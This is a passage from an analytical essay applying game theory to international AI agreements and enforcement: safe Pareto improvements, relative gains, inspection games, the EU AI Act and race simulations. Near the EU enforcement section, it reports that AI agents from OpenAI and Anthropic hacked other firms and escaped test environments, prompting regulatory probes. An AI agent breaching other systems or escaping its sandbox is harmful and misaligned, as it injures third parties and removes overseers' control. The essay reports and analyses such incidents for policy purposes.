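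Relying on hypothetical compensation is more dangerous when the losers have no veto, as with people and countries outside an AI agreement who bear some of its risks.

### Would abundance make agreement easier?

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks AI could make disputes over shares much less important. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he argued that if technology made resources a thousand times more abundant, cooperating would be a safer way to gain than fighting. In a later essay of the same title, he assumes that people value resources logarithmically, so each doubling is worth the same.

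Suppose two states each hold half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50% and they keep equal shares, each gains about 0.6 doublings, while a state that took 90% would gain 1.4. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal share brings 10 doublings and a 90% share brings 10.8. In both cases, a state gains about 0.8 doublings more by taking 90% than by sharing equally, but in the second case it has far more to lose.

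If a failed grab would leave a state with what it has today, then with 50% growth, grabbing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 41%, and with thousandfold growth, only if it is above 92%. Drexler adds that a failed grab could also start a destructive war, which would raise both thresholds.

The essay acknowledges several gaps in its argument. The argument requires leaders to understand the size of the gains before they act, and to treat the future as one large decision instead of a series of small ones. Status is relative, so growth can't give everyone more of it, and the essay calls the desire for power over others "problematic". It also asserts that states with unequal resources can still defend themselves, but relies on other work to support this. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis on the same site, adds that uncertainty should push rivals towards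 cooperation and that greater transparency would let them verify each other's conduct.

Security is the most serious of these gaps. The prospect of becoming a thousand times richer will not reassure a state that fears a rival's decisive military advantage. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* describes the danger as "unilateral imposition", in which an AI or a group of people gains the power to shape the future to its own goals. Abundance does little to satisfy someone who wants that kind of control rather than a share of resources.

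Abundance supports the case for an agreement only if the agreement makes abundance more likely. A race that went well might bring the same growth sooner, so the case for restraint still depends on how much racing adds to the chance of a catastrophe or of being shut out. Drexler's argument strengthens that case, because the richer the future could be, the more a catastrophe would destroy.

### Improvements that need no forecast

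States may fail to agree on a bargain because they disagree about what would happen without one. In the version of Chicken described earlier, if each state expects to race while its rival backs down, each expects a payoff of 7, and neither will accept the 6 from mutual restraint. Even a state that doubts its rival would back down has a reason to claim otherwise while negotiating.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to a game that help despite such disagreements. A safe Pareto improvement leaves every player at least as well off as in the original game, no matter how the players would have played it.

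In one example, two countries dispute an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert, with or without an army, or give way. If both make armed demands, the countries go to war. The countries agree to tell their representatives not to raise armies, but to treat two unarmed demands as just as bad as war.

| What the representatives do | Result in the original game | Result after the change |
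|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 (war) | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, for instance because their contracts reward them as if a clash were still a war. They should therefore make whatever choices they would have made before. The only difference for the countries is that a clash now gives each of them 1 instead of −3. Nobody had to predict how likely a clash was or agree on who deserved the desert.

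This assumes that the representatives never choose an option when another is better whatever the rival does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and scales. The second assumption is reasonable for a representative who cares only about the contract, but a diplomat who also cared about the country, and knew that a clash was harmless, might demand the desert more often.

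In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the players play for themselves. Each player secretly chooses a token, both reveal them, and a binding contract translates the result into real actions and payments. The new game must keep the differences between each player's payoffs in the same proportions, so that nobody has a reason to play differently. In one game of Chicken, the contract turns each payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5. The best payoff stays at 5 and all the others rise, including the payoff from a clash, which goes from −9 to −2 for each player.

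That example works because the game has an extra option that no one would normally choose but that creates enough value to share. The simpler Chicken game between two AI powers has no safe improvement of this kind, even with payments between them. Nothing can improve on the 6 that each power gets from mutual restraint, so the contract must leave that payoff unchanged. Narrowing the range of payoffs around 6 would lower the lone racer's 7, and widening it would lower the 2 from mutual racing.

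Bringing in an outsider makes safe improvements possible in almost any game in which the players have some common interest. The players sell the outsider a contract whose value depends on how the game turns out, much like insurance. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, their new methods, especially payments between players, made safe improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did. For a contest between superpowers, however, it is hard to think of an outsider rich enough to buy such a contract, or able to make the superpowers pay what they owe under it.

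The same ideas could help design a treaty whose rules allow several equilibria. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses safe improvements to compare sets of rules without forecasting which equilibrium will result. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), players let computer programs decide for them, and the programs replace an inefficient outcome with a better one whenever both are built to do so.

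All these methods need commitments that the players can't break, and powerful states lack such commitments. In the desert example, a country that secretly sent an army against an unarmed rival would get 5, compared with at most 2 if it kept its word, and the rival would get −5. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards. These would be easier for states to arrange, but they protect the victim only if it can still punish the breach once it finds out.

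## Whose interests and whose beliefs are counted

The calculations so far have mostly counted two states, taken their payoffs as given, and assumed that both judge the odds the same way. Changing any of these assumptions can change whether an agreement passes a test.

### People outside the deal

Suppose the United States and China can either restrain themselves or pool their chips in a joint crash project to build superintelligence. Restraint is worth 6 to each. The project has a 70% chance of success, worth 10 to each, and a 30% chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone in the world with 0, so its expected value is 7 to each country. If only these two countries are counted, the project is a Pareto improvement over restraint.

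The rest of the world, counted as a third party, gets 10 under restraint. It would be no better off if the project succeeded, so the project lowers its expected payoff to 7.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Joint project | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Both restrain, and the rest of the world pays each of them 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 |

With three parties, the project is no longer a Pareto improvement, and restraint is Pareto optimal. But without payments the project is Pareto optimal too, because the two leaders would lose by giving it up. Only if the rest of the world can pay them does the project become wasteful, since all three parties prefer the last row to it. (This assumes that a payment is worth as much to the recipient as to the payer.)

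Future generations can't pay people today to be careful. Philosophers also dispute whether people who never exist because of a catastrophe are worse off for it, so the Pareto test may leave out what could be the largest loss.

The leaders in this example would accept a risk of up to 40%, but the rest of the world would accept none unless it shared in the benefits. If success raised its payoff from 10 to 12, the rest of the world would accept a risk of up to about 17%.

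The Nash test counts outsiders only if they can act. A country that could refuse to sell the machines that make advanced chips is a player, and the leaders have to consider its response. People who can only suffer the consequences of an agreement have no strategy, so the test does not count them. A dangerous agreement may even be stable because the people it endangers can do nothing about it.

Roussel and colleagues justify their two-player model on the grounds that computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated in very few places. That is a good reason to think only two states could build superintelligence, but it is irrelevant to who would be harmed. They warn of harm to much of humanity, including future generations, yet only the two states have payoffs in their model. In Gan's model, the two states' shares of control after a race always add up to one, which leaves none for any other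 country. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that all humanity could lose a race that at most one side can win.

*The case against international cooperation* (2020) criticises scholars for equating global governance with cooperation. The difference matters for the joint project because the leaders cooperate with each other but impose a risk on everyone else.

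Counting more parties does not always favour caution. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) considers a "successor view", on which shifting consumption from people to AI agents could raise total welfare. Such a shift would still fail the Pareto test because it would leave people worse off.

### When states care about their lead

Suppose that each state in the earlier prisoner's dilemma values only its lead over the other. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both worth 0 to each state. A lone racer, which got 7 to its rival's 3, now gets 4 while its rival gets −4. The game is now zero-sum, since whatever one state gains, the other loses. Every outcome is therefore Pareto optimal, so none fails the test. Even a race that lowered each state's payoff in the earlier game by 100 would pass, because the lead would be unchanged.

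Most governments probably care about both their lead and their absolute position. Catalini and colleagues represent this with a rivalry coefficient, ψ. A state's payoff is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. Suppose a state reaches a capability of 10 if it races and 6 if it restrains itself.

| ψ | Both restrain | Both race | Lone racer | Lone restrainer | What both states prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
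| 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 | Mutual racing |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 | Mutual racing |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | No common preference |
| 1.5 | −3 | −5 | 1 | −9 | Mutual restraint |

Racing is the dominant strategy in every row because it always raises a state's payoff by 4. Catalini and colleagues call the AI arms race a prisoner's dilemma and require only that ψ be positive. But their formula produces one only when ψ is above 1, because below that both states prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint.

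The reason is that the formula leaves out the danger of AI. Even a state indifferent to its rival would cut safety to the minimum under this formula, since safety only slows it down. Catalini and colleagues argue that the risk of defeat is immediate while the risk from misaligned AI lies in the future. That may explain why a government would give less weight to the risk from misaligned AI, but it doesn't justify ignoring that risk.

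Suppose that each state also suffers a shared harm *c* if either races. Both then prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing if *c* > 4(1 − ψ). The threshold is 4 when ψ is 0, and 2 when ψ is 0.5. When ψ is 1, any shared harm makes mutual racing wasteful.

Making restraint stable takes more, because a lone racer gains 4 − *c* whatever the value of ψ. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium only if *c* is at least 4. Rivalry doesn't affect this threshold because racing increases a state's own capability without reducing its rival's. If ψ and *c* are both 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual restraint is worth 0 to each state, mutual racing is worth −1, and a lone racer gets 3.

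The common interest returns only if each state cares about its own destruction even when its rival is destroyed too. A state that cared only about its lead would see no loss in a catastrophe that hit both equally. Roussel and colleagues assume that states care mainly about survival, prosperity and position, which seems more realistic. In their winner-takes-all case, the two states' payoffs would always add up to 1 without the danger, so only the danger gives them a common interest.

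Political scientists debated relative gains long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 1988 Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that states will turn down a deal that benefits them greatly if they expect their partners to gain more. He proposed a formula in which a state subtracts from its own payoff a multiple of the gap between its partner's payoff and its own.

Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) points out that Grieco's formula is milder than his claim. Suppose a deal gives a state 25 and its partner 60. According to the claim, the state should refuse, but if the multiple is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, so it should accept. A multiple of 0.7 is equivalent to a ψ of about 0.41, and no multiple is equivalent to a ψ of 1 or more, so states that follow Grieco's formula always keep some common interest.

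Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what would happen without a deal. A state may resent an ally's larger gain but still join the alliance if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. An AI that nobody controls could be such an enemy.

Duncan Snidal accepted that relative gains can obstruct cooperation between two states, but argued that they matter less as the number of states grows. Suppose a deal gives one state 2 and its partner 3. If they are the only two states, the first falls behind by 1. If there are two other states that gain nothing, the first state's three rivals gain an average of 1, so it moves ahead of that average by 1. Robert Powell argued that states worry about relative gains because of their circumstances, not their preferences. A partner's larger gain is a threat when the partner could use it in a war.

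Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these claims in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco thought that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of answering it, and that Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons to care about relative gains. Snidal replied with a proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions.

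Snidal's argument gives little reason for optimism when there are only two leading AI powers. It should also worry outsiders, since the deal in the example becomes attractive to the first state because both partners pull ahead of everyone else. Powell's argument seems more useful here. It implies that relative gains will obstruct an AI agreement mainly if a lead in AI could become a decisive military advantage, and Aschenbrenner and Fearon disagree about whether it could.

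### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

The Pareto test can give the wrong answer when the parties' beliefs are mistaken, even if the analyst has counted the right parties and knows what they want. Suppose a race is worth 10 to the winner and 0 to the loser, and the added risk lowers each state's expected payoff by 1. Restraint is worth 6 to each. Each state thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so each expects 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 from racing, and abandoning restraint looks like a Pareto improvement.

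The states can't both be right, because their chances of winning can't add up to 160%. A state does better by racing only if its chance of winning is above 70%. That can't be true of both, so at least one state is worse off racing, whatever the true odds. If the odds are even, each gets 4 and both are worse off.

Such disagreements are likely with AI. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. States may therefore judge the balance of power differently and enter a war that each thinks it has a good chance of winning.

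Overconfidence can also undermine the Nash test. In RAND's stag hunt, mutual restraint is worth 6. A state that believes it has a 95% chance of coming first by racing alone, when the real chance is 75%, expects 6.6 from racing and breaks the agreement.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for this kind of agreement, in which people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. Mongin gives the example of a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The others want it because they value that way of life and expect the bridge not to change it. Mongin thinks this unanimous support gives an international organisation no reason to build the bridge.

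The argument is that an observer needs reasons to endorse a choice, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The observer can look only to the reasons of the people involved, and those conflict. Spurious unanimity leaves open whether the bridge is a good or bad idea.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn this idea into a test. A change passes if it meets two conditions:

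- Everyone whom it affects prefers it, given their own beliefs.
- There is at least one belief about the odds that, if everyone shared it, would still make all of them prefer it.

A bet and an investment show how the test works. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third. Both would bet a dollar on it, but the bet fails the test because they couldn't both expect to gain if they shared the same belief. Agnes thinks her idea for a company has a 90% chance of success. Barry thinks the chance is 30%, but he is willing to risk $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. Agnes and Barry disagree more than Ann and Bill, but their deal passes because both would still want it if Barry shared Agnes's belief.

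The race fails the second condition because no shared belief gives both states more than a 70% chance of winning. It is worse than an ordinary bet because it also reduces the total from 12 to 8. An analyst can establish this from the payoffs alone, which is a considerable advantage when governments have reasons to hide their beliefs.

A treaty can also pass when its parties hold conflicting beliefs. The United States might sign a pause because it expects to keep its lead, and China because it expects to catch up. Suppose the pause is worth 9 to whichever state is right and 2 to the other. If both thought the odds were even, each would expect 5.5 from the pause, compared with 4 from the race. The case for the pause therefore doesn't depend on their disagreement, though the disagreement may help them reach a deal.

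Under the no-betting test, an analyst cannot call restraint wasteful just because both states would rather race, but cannot call the race wasteful either, since neither state would choose restraint on its own beliefs. Under a rival criterion from Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, which Gilboa and colleagues discuss, an outcome is wasteful if, for every belief between those of the parties, some alternative would be better for all of them. The race is wasteful by this criterion if the states can make payments to each other. Even if state 1 really had an 80% chance of winning, the race would give the two states 7 and 1, while restraint with a payment of 1.5 from state 2 to state 1 would give them 7.5 and 4.5.

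The no-betting test is also easy to pass if one can invent a scenario that nobody believes in. Suppose the race might bring such abundance that both states would get 9 after counting the risk. Both would prefer racing if they thought this had more than a 40% chance of happening and that they were otherwise equally likely to win. That hypothetical belief is enough for the race to pass, even if both governments are certain that there will be a single winner. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with a similar example. They allow such beliefs because, if the parties disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and all of them may be.

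Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter test that requires everyone to gain according to each party's actual beliefs. Agnes and Barry's deal still passes, but the race no longer does, because if state 1 is right that it has an 80% chance of winning, state 2 gets only 1 from the race.

Requiring people to agree on the odds does not fully solve the problem either. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private, put it back, and say whether the number of white balls drawn is likely to be even. If both have drawn white, each assumes that the other drew black and says that an even number is unlikely. An observer who hears both answers can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. Two governments could likewise agree on a risk estimate that neither would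 keep if they compared their evidence.

All these tests assume that a probability can be mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues concede that their test is pointless if everyone can measure the odds and agree on them, and meaningless if probabilities are only a way of describing choices. The odds of winning an AI race seem to fall between these extremes, because evidence bears on them but doesn't settle them. A government may not have a definite probability in mind, and Gilboa and Samuelson accept in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that their original definition may be too narrow for such cases.

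### Governments and their citizens

A government's payoff may include things that do little for its citizens, such as prestige or its own hold on power. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, a state values coming first at 10 and second at 2, and the shared harm from racing is 1. Suppose its citizens value first place at 7 and second at 5, because they would get most of the benefits of AI either way. Mutual restraint is worth 6 to both the government and the citizens. Racing alone would give the government 7 but the citizens only 5.5. The government would therefore break the agreement, as in a prisoner's dilemma, while its citizens would want to keep it, as in a stag hunt.

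There is some evidence that the American public and the president differ on restricting AI. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, whereas President Trump has opposed global regulation of AI.

Polls don't measure welfare directly either, since people can prefer things that are bad for them. Mongin gives the example of a smoker who would rather keep smoking, and concludes that "a Pareto improvement does not necessarily amount to a welfare improvement". This applies to restraint as well as racing, since people might support a pause without considering the medical advances it would delay.

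Citizens also disagree with each other. Lieshout calls it a methodological decision to treat states as the actors in world politics, and doing so is convenient for predicting whether a treaty will hold. But giving a country of hundreds of millions of people a single payoff means weighing some people's gains against other people's losses, which Pareto wanted to avoid. An agreement that raises both states' payoffs is a Pareto improvement for the two states, even if an engineer at a chip company loses her job because of it. If every citizen counted as a separate party, hardly any treaty would be a Pareto improvement, and a decision to race would not be one either.

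## Inspections, penalties and partial rules

In Gan's agreement game, states settle on a level of monitoring and pay for it in advance, so the monitors make no decisions. A real inspectorate chooses where to send its staff and prefers not to spend money checking a state or company that is complying. This makes it a player with its own payoffs, and as a result obvious remedies such as higher fines can fail.

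### Why neither side can settle

Suppose a company (or a state that has signed a treaty) has to follow a safety rule. The company gains 4 by violating the rule if nobody inspects, and loses 12 if an inspector catches it. The inspectorate loses 1 for each inspection and gains 5 for each violation it catches. Each cell gives the company's payoff first.

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Violate** | −12, 4 | 4, 0 |
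| **Comply** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell of the payoff table is an equilibrium. If the inspectorate always inspects, the company complies. The inspectorate then saves money by not inspecting, the company starts violating, and inspections become worthwhile again.

The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player chooses between actions at random, with fixed probabilities. A player will do this only if the actions are equally good for it, since otherwise it would take the better one. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities must therefore make the other player indifferent between its own actions.

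If the inspectorate inspects with probability *q*, the company expects 4(1 − *q*) − 12*q* = 4 − 16*q* from violating and 0 from complying. These are equal when *q* is one-quarter. If the company violates with probability *v*, the inspectorate expects 5*v* − 1 from inspecting and 0 from staying away. These are equal when *v* is one-fifth. The same numbers could describe an industry in which one company in five violates the rule and inspectors visit one in four, so no one has to choose at random.

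The inspection rate depends only on the company's payoffs, and the violation rate only on the inspectorate's. This has odd consequences for policy.

| Change | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 20% |
| The company loses 36 if caught, instead of 12 | 10% | 20% |
| The company receives 2 whenever it complies | 12.5% | 20% |
| Inspections cost half as much | 25% | 10% |
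| A catch is worth twice as much to the inspectorate | 25% | 10% |

Tripling the penalty makes violations less attractive at first. The inspectorate then finds fewer violations and cuts back on inspections until the company is again indifferent between complying and violating, and the violation rate returns to its previous level.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, drew this conclusion for crime, regulated industries and economic sanctions. He called the usual view the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because it treats a thinking opponent as part of nature. Unlike the weather, the police respond to what people do, and they patrol less when drivers slow down. On this account, a government that wants fewer violations should change the inspectors' incentives, and higher penalties are useful only because they reduce the number of inspections. Tsebelis (1990) argued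 that the claim about crime holds under a wide variety of conditions.

Tsebelis supported his theory with a 1978 review that found too little evidence to conclude that penalties deter. The review supports the theory only weakly, because poor data could hide a real effect. Later field studies have produced conflicting results.

### An inspectorate that keeps its word

Inspection games grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s, as Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) recount in *Inspection Games*. An idea from 1966 undermines Tsebelis's result. The mathematician Michael Maschler considered an inspector who announces an inspection rate and is bound by it. If the rate is slightly above 25%, the company expects to lose by violating, so it complies. Violations fall from 20% to zero with almost no extra inspections. Higher penalties also help, because with a penalty of 36 an announced rate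 of just over 10% is enough.

Tsebelis also considered an inspectorate that plans ahead, and thought the result would be the same, because inspectors who saw violations stop would want to inspect less. That is true if they are free to cut back, but a committed inspectorate has given up that freedom, for example through equipment that reports automatically or a law that fixes the number of inspections.

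A catch could be worth 5 to the inspectorate because an undetected violation does 5 of harm, or because someone pays it a reward of 5. If the inspectorate can't commit to an inspection rate, the violation rate in the mixed equilibrium is 20% in both cases, but if it can commit, it would announce very different inspection rates in the two cases.

| What the inspectorate wants | Payoff without commitment | Rate it would announce | Violation rate | Payoff with commitment |
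|---|---|---|---|---|
| To prevent undetected violations | −1 | Just over 25% | 0% | About −0.25 |
| To collect rewards for catches | 0 | Just under 25% | 100% | About 1 |

An inspectorate funded by rewards for catching violators does best by inspecting slightly too rarely to deter anyone. Tsebelis's advice to increase inspectors' rewards for catching violators is therefore risky if inspectors can choose how often they inspect.

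A fixed quota of visits causes another problem, because the company can count them. Melvin Dresher studied this situation, and von Stengel (2014) generalised his model in *Recursive Inspection Games*. Suppose the inspectorate can make one surprise visit in four quarters, and the company can violate once. With the same payoffs, von Stengel's formulas give a one-in-seven chance of a visit in the first quarter. If the visit is still unused, the chance rises to one in six in the second quarter, one in five in the third and certainty in the fourth.

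If the inspectorate commits to this schedule, the company complies until the visit and can violate safely afterwards. A treaty with a small annual quota of inspections would have the same weakness. Giving every quarter an independent chance of inspection slightly above 25% would remove this weakness. The average would still be about one visit a year, but the inspectorate would need enough money for years with three or four.

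### Other objections and a laboratory test

The political scientists William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook replied to Tsebelis in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990). Bianco thought the game should be repeated. Repetition matters for AI because a regulator meets the same few companies repeatedly. If it cut back inspections whenever it found nothing, the companies would learn to wait until it did. The regulator therefore has a reason to build a reputation for persistence, which could work much like commitment. Ordeshook alleged technical errors and thought the game needed more than two players. For example, a legislature that sets the inspectorate's budget may care about violations even when the inspectors don't.

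Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, found that Tsebelis's result holds in some games but not in others, depending on how a player is linked to others in a similar position. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) replaces perfectly rational players with evolving populations and finds that the paradox may also depend on the number of players.

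The result in the running example no longer holds if the inspectorate has too few inspectors. Suppose it has enough staff for an inspection rate of only 15%. With a penalty of 12, the company expects to gain 1.6 by violating, so it always does. With a penalty of 36, the inspectorate needs an inspection rate of only 10%, which it has the staff for, and violations fall from 100% to 20%.

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the theory on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Rauhut and Junker (2009) give further details in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Then, for 30 rounds with changing partners, half could steal from each other and the other half could inspect them. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered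 a theft. The penalty for a thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, and the order varied between sessions.

The observed figures in the table are the ranges that contain the middle half of the round averages.

| | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspections, predicted | Inspections, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 6, low penalty first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
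| Penalty of 6, high penalty first | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| Penalty of 25, low penalty first | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Penalty of 25, high penalty first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less when the penalty rose, as Tsebelis would expect, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. Theft also fell, which the theory does not predict. In Rauhut and Junker's simulations, players whose decisions were about half random behaved similarly. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters people because they reason imperfectly about each other.

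Rauhut also found that people learn slowly in these games, which may matter more for AI than the final equilibrium. If an inspectorate takes three years to notice that violations have fallen and reduce its staff, a higher penalty deters them for those three years, which could be most of the time the rule is needed.

### The European Commission as inspector

The European Union's AI Act began to impose duties on providers of general-purpose AI models in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. In the game, this corresponds to an inspection rate of zero for a year.

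The Commission can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them and require companies to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that evaluations can extend to source code. A company that has broken the rules might prefer to refuse a request for information, but the Commission can fine it for the refusal alone, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. That fine removes the incentive to refuse only if it is close to the fine for the violation.

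The running example fits a company that would gain 1% of its turnover by neglecting a duty and would lose 3% if caught. Such a company would neglect the duty only if the chance of getting caught were no more than 25%. If releasing a model early were worth 6% of turnover, the chance would have to be above 67% for the same fine to deter the company. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a company far more than the fine.

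Tsebelis's argument applies to the Commission if it decides case by case whether to evaluate a model and considers an evaluation wasted if it finds nothing. Raising the maximum fine from 3% to 9% would then lead mainly to fewer evaluations. Maschler's argument would apply if the Commission committed itself to a programme, such as funding evaluations of one in every three new models, chosen by lot. Its new powers allow such a programme but do not create one.

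So far, the Commission has mostly reacted to incidents. Its AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the case as the first test of the rules. The firms affected include Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December and that formal proceedings could open that month.

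In cases like this, the company acts first and the regulator responds to what it sees. *Commitment versus Flexibility* analyses enforcement games with this order of moves. Earlier writers had dismissed it because they thought an offender could not credibly commit to breaking the law. In the running example, an inspectorate that saw a violation before deciding whether to inspect would always do so, because catching a violation is worth more to it than an inspection costs. The company would know this and comply.

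That reasoning covers only violations that become known. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments. If disclosure leads to an investigation, a company whose agents escape unnoticed has a reason not to report it, unless concealment carries a much higher penalty than the incident itself.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, partly because it has a research exemption. In the game, legal doubt does more harm than a low fine. Suppose courts would overturn half of all penalties, leaving the company with its gain and the inspectorate with nothing. Deterring the company would then require a 50% chance of inspection instead of 25%. Catching a violation would be worth only 2.5 on average to the inspectorate, so the equilibrium violation rate would double to 40%.

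### When fixing one problem makes things worse

A rule that works perfectly on the companies it covers can still do harm if other companies keep racing. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy can't meet one of the many conditions for Pareto optimality, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy. A reform that would improve an otherwise efficient economy may therefore leave people worse off in a flawed one.

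A monopolist runs a factory that pollutes. Each unit costs 2 to make and causes 4 of harm to the neighbours, and customers will buy *Q* units at a price of 10 − *Q*. The best output for society is 4 units. The monopolist restricts output to keep the price high, and with these numbers it also chooses 4 units.

| Policy | Output | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both problems alone | 4 | 8 |
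| Break up the monopoly only | 8 | 0 |
| Charge for the pollution only | 2 | 6 |
| Do both | 4 | 8 |

The two problems cancel out, so fixing only one makes society worse off. Usually they would cancel only partly, but the number of problems a reform removes would still be a poor measure of its value.

Gan finds a similar effect in AI policy. The simulations use the same leader and follower as the agreement game, but without an agreement. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The monthly risk of catastrophe rises with the capability of the models in use and the speed of development, and falls as safety research accumulates. In the main version, the danger ends when the first country finishes.

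Two of the rules that Gan tests slow the leader down as its AI becomes more powerful. A risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the monthly risk below a limit. A research lag makes developers use months-old models for AI-assisted research. Without a rival, these rules would lower the leader's risk of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% and 68%, respectively. But they raise the global risk if the follower keeps racing.

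| Rule in the leading country | Global risk | Risk from the leader | Risk from the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Research lag | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| 12-month pause, with all computing power going to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| 25% of computing power for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| 5% for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 11% | 31% |
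| 12-month pause, with safety research continuing | 29% | 19% | 10% |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The ceiling and the lag fail because they cause delay late in development, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then has time to catch up, with a very capable system but less safety knowledge. Fixed shares for research and safety spread the delay over the whole period. The 25% safety requirement on its own doesn't slow the leader, so it gives the follower no extra time.

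The rule that is best without a rival can also be far too strict when there is one. If the leader could ignore the follower, and safety research stayed at its usual level, the leader would do best to use 0.06% of its computing power for capability research, with a 6% risk of catastrophe. But if the follower is racing, it would overtake a leader using that share after about 13.6 months. The leader's best constant share against a racing follower is 2.5%, with a global risk of 57%.

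These results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower completes its project anyway, the global risk is 99% without any rule, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the lag. The two rules then do no extra harm, but most of the others also help much less. The 12-month pause with safety research still leaves a risk of 94%. The same pause would leave a risk of 62% if the follower's safety research were as productive as the leader's, or 47% if the follower instead adopted half of the leader's safety advances. Sharing safety research could therefore be worth more than slowing down alone.

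The 75% risk is another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the percentages are illustrative. The order of the rules is more informative, as is the finding that a rule can pass a domestic test and fail a global one. The EU's powers are partial in this sense because they cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, but not a laboratory that stays out of that market. If such a laboratory were a serious rival, Gan's results suggest that the Commission should require more safety research from the companies it can reach before it forces them to slow down late in development.

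### Regulators with aims of their own

Governments often can't see how hard their inspectors work. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that delegates monitoring to an agent and observes only how many offenders the agent catches. A low number could mean that few companies broke the rules or that the agent barely looked.

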